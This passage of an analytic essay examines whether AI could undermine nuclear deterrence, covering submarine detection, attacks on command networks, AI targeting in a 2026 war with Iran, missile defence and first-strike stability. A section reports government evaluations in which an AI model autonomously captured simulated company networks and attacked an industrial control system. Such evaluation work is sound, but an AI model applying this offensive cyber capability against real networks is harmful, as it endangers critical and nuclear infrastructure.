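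An article that appeared in both the UK Defence Journal and Asia Times presents AI as transforming submarine hunting. AI can combine weak signals from many sources. A single odd sound might mean little, but together with other data it might give a confident detection. AI can also work without tiring and learn how submarines move to predict where they will be.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only gradually. Under the spreading rule, software that could recognise a signal half as strong would increase the range by about 41 percent, from 10 km to 14 km. The navy would then need half as many sensors to cover the same area, but this gain would not expose submarines across a whole ocean.

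Combining sensors reduces false alarms, as it does on land. Suppose three independent sensors each raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If an alert requires all three to agree, false alarms fall to one in a million. But if each sensor detects a real submarine half the time, all three will detect it together only one time in eight. A better method pools the raw recordings before deciding whether anything is there, which preserves evidence too faint to register as a detection on any single sensor. However, this sends far more data through the communication network, which defenders can jam or cut.

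Some limits on detection remain however good the software is. Each sensor may have to classify thousands or millions of sound samples an hour, nearly all of which contain no submarine. A setting sensitive enough to detect faint targets also produces too many false contacts. Tracking programs can join these into convincing tracks, and above a certain density of false contacts they lose the real targets even with unlimited computing power.

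According to Stefanick, the most successful applications combine neural networks with knowledge of ocean physics, and the published ones still perform worse when the signal is weak relative to the noise. No comprehensive public study has tested how well they work as noise and sound transmission vary by place and season. The defender again has better training data, because it can record its home waters continuously and check the recordings against the known movements of its own ships. Defenders could also use AI to generate false submarine sounds, although Stefanick doubts this would be revolutionary because playing a recording of a real submarine already works fairly well.

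### Illustration: covering a million square kilometres

Suppose a missile submarine patrols an area of one million square kilometres, and each sensor detects it with certainty within 10 km. One sensor covers a circle of about 314 square kilometres, so covering the area would take about 3,200 sensors if the circles fit together without overlapping. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so even the most efficient pattern takes about 3,850.

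| Detection range | Area covered by one sensor | Minimum number of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3 sq km | 318,000 |
| 5 km | 79 sq km | 12,700 |
| 10 km | 314 sq km | 3,200 |
| 30 km | 2,827 sq km | 350 |
| 60 km | 11,310 sq km | 90 |

The table shows why people who disagree about detection range reach such different conclusions. Tripling the range from 10 to 30 km cuts the number of sensors by a factor of nine. A navy could plausibly maintain 350 sensors, but not 318,000.

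The sensors also need power and a way to report what they hear. If the 3,200 sensors last two years on average, crews must replace more than four every day. If each sensor makes one decision a minute and wrongly reports a submarine once in 10,000 decisions, operators receive about 460 false contacts a day. Lowering the error rate to one in a million would reduce this to about five, but the sensors would probably miss more real submarines. The defender could also destroy sensors or add decoys.

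### Forecasts of transparent oceans

The Australian National University report *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) forecast that the long-term trend would overcome these obstacles. It concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. It described a dense future network of sensors in space, in the air, at the surface and under water that would measure sound, magnetism, wakes, chemicals, living organisms and radiation. It also forecast that progress in hiding submarines would lower the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

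The forecast came from a workshop in May 2019. Participants listed relevant developments, such as better batteries and underwater communication, and gave each a starting probability of 50 percent. They then judged how strongly one development would drive another, using values of 75 or 90 percent. Software combined these judgements with opinions from technical papers, including work by Cote and by Jonathan Gates on the threat that autonomous vehicles pose to missile submarines.

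This method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the result is still a summary of expert opinion. Twelve of the model's 13 links lead towards transparent oceans, and only one, progress in hiding submarines, leads away. Bradbury and colleagues define a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large objects such as submarines. Detecting a submarine is easier than following it, and much easier than locating a whole fleet at one moment. Bradbury later went further and wrote that the submarine era would probably end in the 2050s.

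Experts within the same university project disagreed. Rory Medcalf, who headed the college that ran it, acknowledged in the foreword to the 2020 report that the naval scholar Norman Friedman expected missile submarines to become less vulnerable. Friedman thought better knowledge of the oceans would help submarines choose places where they are hard to find. Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, accepted that it was fair to ask whether a new American class of submarines, expected to cost about $128 billion, could stay hidden. He answered that this depends on whose submarines are hiding, who is hunting them, and where.

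According to most of the newest assessments, submarines are likely to remain hard to find. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. The UK Defence Journal article, by contrast, suggested that by the 2030s the oceans might be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. In September 2025, The Guardian observed that many reports of rapid progress in detection were speculative and that most came from China. Secret programmes could be more advanced than the public research, but the same physical limits would apply to them.

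Stefanick and the Australian forecast differ partly because they cover different periods, with his 20 years ending in the mid-2040s. The difference matters for governments now buying submarines that will still be in service in the 2050s. The evidence for the nearer period is stronger because Stefanick can test specific sensors against known physical limits, whereas Bradbury and colleagues rely partly on sensors that nobody has invented yet. A new sensor that could detect a slow, deep submarine from tens of kilometres away would be a good reason to revise his conclusion, but faster computers alone would not.

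*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examined how warming oceans affect submarine hunting. *Climate change may make it harder to spot submarines* (2025) reports estimates that detection range could fall from 60 km to 20 km in the Bay of Biscay, off France, but rise from 10 km to 45 km for North Korean submarines in the Sea of Japan. Because the area a sensor covers grows with the square of its range, hunters would need nine times as many sensors in the Bay of Biscay and about a twentieth as many in the Sea of Japan. These estimates assume a worst-case emissions scenario that most scientists now consider unrealistic, so the real changes would probably be smaller.

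### Why some fleets are more exposed than others

The United States has 14 missile submarines, which are probably the quietest in the world. They can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Covering just 20 million square kilometres would take at least 64,000 sensors, each with a detection range of 10 km. American submarines can therefore patrol without escorts, and an attacker would have to find every one of them at sea.

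China's submarines mostly stay in nearby seas, and to reach the open Pacific they must pass through straits where the United States and Japan have acoustic sensors. They are also noisier than American submarines, although probably less so than in the past. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress that the US Navy could not be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He argued that the Navy should follow each one whenever it went on patrol.

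China can partly compensate by defending its home waters. Aircraft, mines and seabed sensors there can threaten American attack submarines, and the longer an intruder searches, the more likely it is to pass a sensor. Suppose an intruder takes an average of 60 days to find a Chinese missile submarine, and Chinese sensors take an average of 30 days to find the intruder. If both searches are random, China has a two-in-three chance of finding the intruder first. China is also midway through what Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, called "arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power" since the Cold War. But defending home waters keeps ships and aircraft from other missions, and an American search for ordinary Chinese attack submarines could endanger the missile submarines nearby. Russia protects its submarines similarly in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

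Britain and France have easier access to the Atlantic, but each may have just one of its four missile submarines at sea. A rival with a 50 percent chance of locating any given submarine would then have a 50 percent chance of finding the whole force at sea, compared with about 0.4 percent if there were eight submarines and the chance of finding each was independent. A rival might also need only to follow that one submarine from port, without searching the ocean. Even so, a single submarine in the Atlantic is very hard to find. In 2009 the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French missile submarine Le Triomphant collided there, and Stefanick cites the accident as an example of how hard modern submarines are to detect, even from another submarine.

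## Attacks on command networks, and missile defence

An attacker who could not find every launcher and submarine might still prevent retaliation by stopping launch orders from reaching the surviving forces, or by shooting down the missiles those forces fired. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, discussed both methods on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, but that preserving it will involve a costly and dangerous arms race.

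### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker could break into the computers that carry a nuclear launch order, jam radio links by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, or kill the leaders authorised to give the order. Strategists call this last kind of attack decapitation.

The American command system has more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts and target airborne ones. It would help much less against the deepest bunkers, which are hard to destroy rather than hard to find. Some are about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit.

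The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in a decapitation strike within 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces, led by Khamenei's son. The case is only a partial guide to attacks on nuclear states, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and a nuclear order needs valid codes as well as a new leader. Some nuclear states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

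Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system. Intruders might shut down early warning, feed it false data or interrupt the transmission of orders. Even a delay could give an attacker more time to hit launchers and submarines.

States protect their command networks from intruders partly by isolating them. If a network has no connection to the internet, malicious software has to enter through a supplier, a maintenance device or an insider. Old analog equipment also has little or no software to attack. The United States is now replacing such equipment with digital systems, a change that the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) describes as part of a long-overdue modernisation. The new systems may be more capable, but they contain more code in which an attacker could find flaws.

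Redundancy protects an order by giving it several routes. Suppose an order can travel through five independent channels, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all five is about 59 percent, so the order has about a 41 percent chance of getting through. But if all five run the same faulty software, one successful intrusion might disable them all. States therefore use different software and radio frequencies for different channels.

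An intruder would probably need to enter the network long before the attack and remain there unnoticed. Discovery could be disastrous, because the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network and would have to build a copy from incomplete intelligence. Even a state's own experts face a similar difficulty. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* observes that no existing model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

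### What tests of AI hacking show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises in which it had to exploit a weakness to find hidden data. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025.

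AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which the April version had never done. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the industrial control system attack as having seven steps.

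These are large improvements in a short time, but the tests were much easier than an attack on a nuclear network. AISI gave the model access to the simulated network at the start. Nobody was defending that network, it lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, but that the tests could not establish whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI expected later models to be more capable, but even a perfect score on the same simulations would not show whether they could attack well-defended systems.

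A given success rate is also less useful to an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation than to a criminal, who can try another company after failing. The attacker has to disable every important channel at about the same time and may get only one attempt. Attacks on suppliers and contractors may be the greater danger, because their networks could resemble AISI's simulations more closely than the command system does.

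Defenders can use the same models to find faults in their own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test version of their own research platform and found a previously unknown fault that would have let intruders impersonate other users. The owners of a nuclear network could search it with full access to its design, which an outsider would lack.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

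The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operations in Iran. It had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving US Air Force officer. The main software it used was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other information from more than 150 sources.

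Maven included Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the combined system proposed hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, described a more limited role for AI. Its spokesman told Manson that AI initially screened data so that human analysts could concentrate on analysis and verification (*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026). TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

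Commanders said AI saved them a lot of time. One general said it had cut the time to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. However, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance for Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The public accounts do not separate the effect of the software from that of earlier planning and overwhelming air power.

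On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Reported deaths range from 156 to 175. TRT World reported preliminary findings that officers had used outdated intelligence. A wall had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. Whether AI contributed to the mistake has not been publicly established. In September, critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

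### When a conventional campaign hits nuclear systems

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, networks or bases, so that an attack on one also hits the other. A satellite that warns of nuclear missiles may also detect conventional ones, and a command post may direct both kinds of force. An enemy fighting a conventional war would therefore have ordinary military reasons to attack them. A country that lost several warning satellites and command posts within an hour could think a disarming strike had begun.

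A state whose command network is attacked might respond with nuclear weapons even if the attacker had used none. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that nuclear-armed states have begun to include advanced conventional threats in their nuclear doctrines. They also warn that AI could help states without nuclear weapons attack nuclear command systems.

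Faster targeting increases this danger because a campaign can hit more sites before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose one target in 500 also served nuclear forces without the attacker knowing. At the rates seen in Iran, the attacker would hit two such sites on the first day and 26 in 38 days. The country under attack would also have less time between losses to ask what the attacker intended.

As the Minab strike suggests, such a mistake could happen if a database still listed a command post as purely conventional years after its owner had given it a nuclear role. Software could block strikes on sites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, but only if the attacker knew which sites did, and the owner may keep that secret. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent harm to civilians, so they do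 not get them. Protections for nuclear sites could be neglected in the same way. The war did not test this danger, because Iran had no nuclear forces.

### "Left of launch" operations

"Left of launch" is the part of a timeline before a missile takes off. A left-of-launch operation tries to stop the missile during that period by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. A 2019 American review made attacks on missiles before launch part of missile defence. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

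The New Republic argues that the AI used in Iran is moving into such operations against nuclear forces. There is some evidence of interest in this use. Rhombus Power, an American company that sells AI predictions, has a $200 million US Air Force contract for software to support strategic decisions, and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. The United States also has reason to want such tools. According to the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, US strategy still includes destroying enemy nuclear forces to limit the damage they could do.

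None of this shows that the US military has used Maven, or a system developed from it, against another state's nuclear weapons. That is the magazine's inference, and a plausible one, because software that finds and ranks conventional targets could also examine missile bases. But success in Iran is weak evidence that a disarming strike would work. The Americans could bomb for weeks, check the results and attack again. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that his target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran kept fighting. In a nuclear attack, the other side could fire any weapons missed in the first round before the second began.

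Rhombus's published accuracy is also far below what such a strike would require. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were correct. If a rival prepared a nuclear launch on one day in 1,000, and the software classified 78 percent of days correctly whether or not a launch was coming, only about one alarm in 280 would be genuine. But better intelligence can also prevent escalation. Rhombus officials say their system once identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear preparations.

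### What AI could add to missile defence

A defence against intercontinental missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, predict each warhead's path and hit the warhead with an interceptor. The warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy contrasts this task with that of Israel's Iron Dome, which protects small areas from small rockets. The American system would probably stop a single missile, but many arriving together could overwhelm it.

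Decoys make missile defence much harder. Space has almost no air to slow a light object, so a balloon can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Defenders have to tell them apart by small differences in heat, radar reflection or movement. Machine learning could help by comparing measurements from several sensors. It could also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

As in the search for launchers, rivals could hide or falsify the examples the software learns from, here by altering missile tests they expect others to watch. An attacker can also avoid the defence with hypersonic glide vehicles or weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

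The United States is nevertheless expanding its defences under a programme called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors based in space. In its defence policy bill for 2026, Congress approved $901 billion and added more than $2 billion to President Trump's request for nuclear modernisation and strategic missile defence, according to Liang (2026). Winter-Levy said in the interview that the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not Russia's. That would average $175 billion a year, almost a fifth of the $901 billion.

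### Illustration: saturating a missile defence

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defence fires two at each object and their failures are independent, it stops a given warhead 96 percent of the time. Suppose also that nine decoys accompany each warhead and the defence can't tell which object is the warhead, so it has to fire at all ten.

| Warheads | Interceptors fired | Average number getting through | Chance that none gets through |
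|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4 | 2% |

Software that recognised 90 percent of the decoys would reduce the interceptors needed against 20 warheads from 400 to 76. But if it also mistook 5 percent of the warheads for decoys, the chance of stopping all 20 would fall from 44 to 16 percent. The defence could also fire at doubtful objects, but that would use more interceptors.

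Missile defence matters most when combined with a first strike. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one had only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defence stops 96 percent of warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to 82 percent. Rivals may therefore regard even a modest defence as a threat. The defence is much less likely to stop every warhead if the attacker misses one missile submarine. Winter-Levy says that a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, of which about eight would get through on average.

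### Could a large lead in AI end deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the defender only has to create doubt, because the attacker needs near certainty. The attacker must overcome submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command networks together, and can't test the whole operation in advance. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's locations for all of China's nuclear weapons enough to stake the country on them. Many countermeasures, such as additional decoys and netting over roads, need no advanced technology.

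They add that leaders might not use the ability even if they had it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as aggressors. But Winter-Levy acknowledges a dispute over how complete a strike has to be. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is of little use if the rest can still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If they are right, AI could matter much more, because it would not have to make the attack perfect.

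In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, argues that deterrence could fail because disarming a rival has been too expensive rather than impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work in designing and producing military equipment, which might cut the equipment's cost to a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices for new missiles. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also reduce the deaths from an attack from millions to tens of thousands, which Pimpale thinks could make leaders more willing to order one.

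Pimpale's example of missile defence costs assumes a larger saving than he forecasts. In the example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor initially costs $10 million. A tenfold saving would make their costs equal, but he assumes an interceptor price of $100,000, a hundredfold saving. Even at that price, firing 20 interceptors at one missile and its nine decoys would cost $2 million. The defence would cost less than the missile only if it could recognise most of the decoys.

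Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and production and operations the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, production would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale expects it to become somewhat cheaper, because production includes office work and the price of specialised parts mostly reflects design and testing. His plan for finding submarines also relies on satellite radar, which works poorly against slow, deep submarines, and on lasers, which work poorly through cloud.

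Both sides agree that speed matters. Winter-Levy says that dangerous "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI gave one state an advantage faster than its rivals could adapt. Rivals would have years of warning of the most visible parts of Pimpale's plan, such as a huge system of interceptors or ocean sensors, because they would see them being built. They might have no warning of a sudden improvement in finding launchers if it came from better software for analysing intelligence that the attacker already collected.

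Warning helps only if a state can respond in time. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop a disarming capability in two to five years. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the first American Columbia-class submarine will take about 11 years to build, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. The three work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. They knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but cautioned that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret. They recommend preparing several different means of retaliation so that no single discovery could defeat them all, and admit that this could start an arms race. They also warn that a state a few months behind in AI might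 attack its rival's AI infrastructure before the gap widened.

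## How doubt about survival changes nuclear postures

Submarines and missile forces take years to build, so governments have to act on forecasts of what their rivals will be able to find. AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike on a large nuclear power possible soon, but if leaders fear that it will, they may still change how they arm and alert their forces.

### Why belief can matter before capability

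Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, but an attacker can at least test its tracking software on old recordings and images. The defender has to guess at software it has never seen. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares this problem with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters in the days and weeks after the test, yet some senior American officials refused to believe the result despite this evidence. The essay is mainly about a future AI more capable than any human, and it predicts that there will be no equivalent of the filters for detecting one. The same problem applies to simpler software, because a satellite looks the same from outside whatever program examines its pictures.

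States also have reasons to mislead each other. A state with a good tracking program would probably keep quiet about it so that rivals don't change their routines, while a state with a poor one might exaggerate what it can do. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that American officials should tone down claims about AI wonder weapons because such claims could worsen nuclear competition with Russia and China.

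Planners tend to assume the worst because underestimating a rival could leave their state without a deterrent, which is worse than wasting money by overestimating one. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and wants 20 to survive an attack. If its best estimate is that the rival could destroy half, it has more than enough. If it plans for a rival that could destroy 95 percent, only five would survive, and it would need 400 launchers. A rumour that the rival had this capability could therefore lead the state to quadruple its force, even if its best estimate did not change.

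In *Against racing to AGI*, a critique of the competition to build AI that matches people at every mental task, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that the mere impression that a rival can locate a state's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. That state would move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. They argue from incentives and give no example of this happening.

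Doubt also discourages the attacker, who needs near certainty before striking. According to the Modern War Institute essay, uncertainty could either encourage arms racing and aggressive intelligence gathering or reduce the pressure to strike first. Both could happen at once.

### The first-strike calculation

Suppose a leader in a crisis believes there is a probability q that the other side is about to strike. The leader's country would suffer a loss of L1 if it struck first, L2 if the other side did, and none if there were peace. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of q × L2, compared with a certain loss of L1 from striking first. Striking first looks better only if q is greater than L1/L2.

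With secure retaliation, L1 is close to L2 because the victim could hit back with nearly its full force. The threshold is therefore near 1, and a leader would have to be almost certain of an enemy attack before launching their own. If better tracking halves L1, the threshold falls to about 0.5. Rivals can make the same calculation, so if both have the technology, each knows that the other now needs much less certainty to launch.

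| Situation | L1 | L2 | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully secure retaliation | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Tracking halves the loss from striking first | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| The same tracking, with a 30 percent chance that it fails completely | 65 | 100 | 0.65 |

The last row shows the effect of the attacker's doubts. A cautious defender might still plan for a threshold of 0.5, because it cannot tell how much the attacker trusts its own software.

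If only one side can track the other's weapons, vulnerability alone does not lower the weaker side's threshold. If the weaker side struck first, most of its rival's weapons would survive, so it would suffer about as much as if it had waited. Its estimate of q does change, because it knows that its rival's threshold has fallen. It would have a further motive to fire early only if it wanted to keep something it would lose along with its weapons, such as the power to bargain over how the war ends.

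*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) used the same principle to assess American and Soviet forces. It compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. It defined stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis.

Kent and Thaler (1990) judged in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that this stability was robust at the time but that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it. A simple example suggests why. Suppose losses are proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, and a defence can stop 30. If the enemy could deliver 300 warheads in a first strike but only 50 in retaliation, the defence reduces L2 from 300 to 270 and L1 from 50 to 20, so the threshold falls from 0.17 to 0.07.

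### Can fear feed on itself?

Schelling concluded that mutual suspicion cannot turn a small danger of attack into a large one if both leaders calculate carefully and know the facts. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some known probability of attacking irrationally or by accident.

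With these values, a side should attack only if the probability that the other will attack irrationally is above 0.5. If that probability is 0.2 for both sides, each can see that neither has a reason to attack, so worrying about the other's worries does not raise the risk of war. If it is 0.8 for one side, the other attacks first, and war becomes certain.

This result assumes that both sides know the numbers. Secret tracking software makes that assumption less realistic, because neither side knows how much the other expects to gain by striking first.

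Schelling found that fear of attack can grow gradually when states respond to it by adjusting their warning systems. A warning system may miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given technology, reducing one error usually increases the other. A state that fears an attack will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real one. It then becomes more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too.

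Suppose each side's chance of launching by mistake in a crisis is 1 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 2 percent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 percent, and if each adds all of it, both chances keep rising.

A rich state may therefore gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him. But he cautioned that some technical improvements would lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

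### What the calculation leaves out

Besides striking or waiting, a leader can negotiate, disperse forces or give way. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identifies four general conditions that ensure a game is completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, so that advantage alone is not enough to make a crisis unstable.

A leader may also expect to lose something, such as a disputed territory, even if waiting avoids war. If that loss is c, the threshold becomes (L1 − c)/(L2 − c). With L1 at 50, L2 at 100 and c at 20, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. But a leader might wait even when q is above the threshold, because striking makes a catastrophe certain and waiting leaves a chance of avoiding one.

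Nuclear war could begin without a deliberate decision to strike first. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute that neither state considers worth a nuclear first strike, but in which conventional fighting might still escalate out of control. Schelling similarly described limited war as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies crises by the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation, but the first-strike calculation covers only the incentive.

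The danger of nuclear war may also discourage smaller wars. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), an incentive to strike first greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. If the chance of a conventional war fell from 10 to 2 percent, while the chance that such a war becomes nuclear rose from 5 to 20 percent, the overall chance of nuclear war by this route would change little, from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Real leaders might not become so much more careful, especially if they did not realise that the danger had increased.

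### More weapons, dispersal and faster launch

A frightened state can change its nuclear posture instead of attacking or doing nothing. Changing posture is far easier to justify than starting a nuclear war.

The simplest change is to build more weapons. Schelling considered a state that needs ten missiles left after an enemy strike. Suppose both sides have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles, and each missile has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's. With 20 missiles each, ten survive on average, which is just enough. With 200 each, 100 survive. Extra missiles help less against tracking software, because a program that recognises one launcher by some feature may recognise all the others that share it. The rival also cannot be sure that the new weapons are only for retaliation.

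Dispersing launchers helps them survive without adding weapons, but starting to disperse them can be dangerous because it gives a rival a reason to strike before the move is complete. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and keeps 20 away from base, and an attacker could destroy all of those at base and half of the rest, leaving 10. If the state had 80 away from base, 40 would survive. A rival that saw the dispersal begin would know that waiting could quadruple the retaliation it faced. The state could reduce this danger by keeping more launchers in the field all the time, but that would cost more, increase wear and create more chances for accidents.

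Launch on warning makes hiding missiles less important, since a missile that has been launched cannot be destroyed on the ground. If the rival believes the threat, it gains little by tracking launchers, and L1 rises back towards L2. But the state depends on its warning system being right, and the rival may try to blind that system first. Both sides may therefore feel safer from deliberate attack while the risk of an accidental one increases.

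Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, for example if they lose contact with the leadership. It makes killing the leader or cutting communications less useful to an attacker, but it also increases the number of people who could make a terrible mistake. If each of ten commanders had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly using that authority in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1 percent.

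Horowitz suggests that AI could encourage both launch on warning and pre-delegation even if it finds no hidden weapons. If AI speeds up conventional warfare, leaders may fear losing so quickly that they have no time for a considered decision about nuclear weapons. But he also points out that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and short deadlines, so even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence.

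North Korea has announced a policy that resembles pre-delegation. In 2022 it stated that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute essay interprets this as a possible sign of interest in full automation. The quoted wording does not mention AI and could equally describe standing orders to human officers.

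### China's build-up as a test

China is the best public test of these responses because its forces have changed so much. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found roughly 300 missile silos under construction across three fields in northern China. Estimates of the Chinese stockpile have grown from about 350 warheads that year to 620 in 2026. Together with the satellites and radars that Kristensen and Korda describe, the silos would allow China to launch on warning.

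China's actions only partly match the predicted responses. It is building more weapons and preparing to launch them faster, but putting missiles in silos is the opposite of dispersing them. China also appears to store most of its warheads separately from its missiles, which would prevent much of the force from launching within minutes. There is no clear public sign that it has pre-delegated launch authority.

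Few of the silos would survive an American attack. At the 90 percent success rate that Lieber and Press estimated for a modern American warhead, an attack with two warheads per silo would leave about three of 300 intact. It would use 600 warheads, about a third of those the United States has deployed. The silos therefore make most sense as a way to use up American warheads, or as a base for missiles that would be launched before an attack lands.

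Either purpose would suit a state that no longer trusted its mobile launchers to stay hidden, perhaps partly because it feared AI-assisted tracking. However, accurate American missiles would be reason enough to launch silo-based weapons early, and American missile defence to build more warheads. China may also want a larger arsenal for prestige, or to deter American nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan.

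The timing suggests that AI was at most a minor cause of China's nuclear build-up when it began. A Chinese military textbook discussed launching on warning in 2013, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. AI could matter more to later decisions, such as whether to keep expanding the force or put warheads on more missiles in peacetime. China has not explained its build-up in enough detail for outsiders to separate its motives. A sudden increase in decoys and tunnels for mobile launchers would be better evidence that China fears tracking than additional silos would be.

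### Horowitz on confidence and dangerous uses of AI

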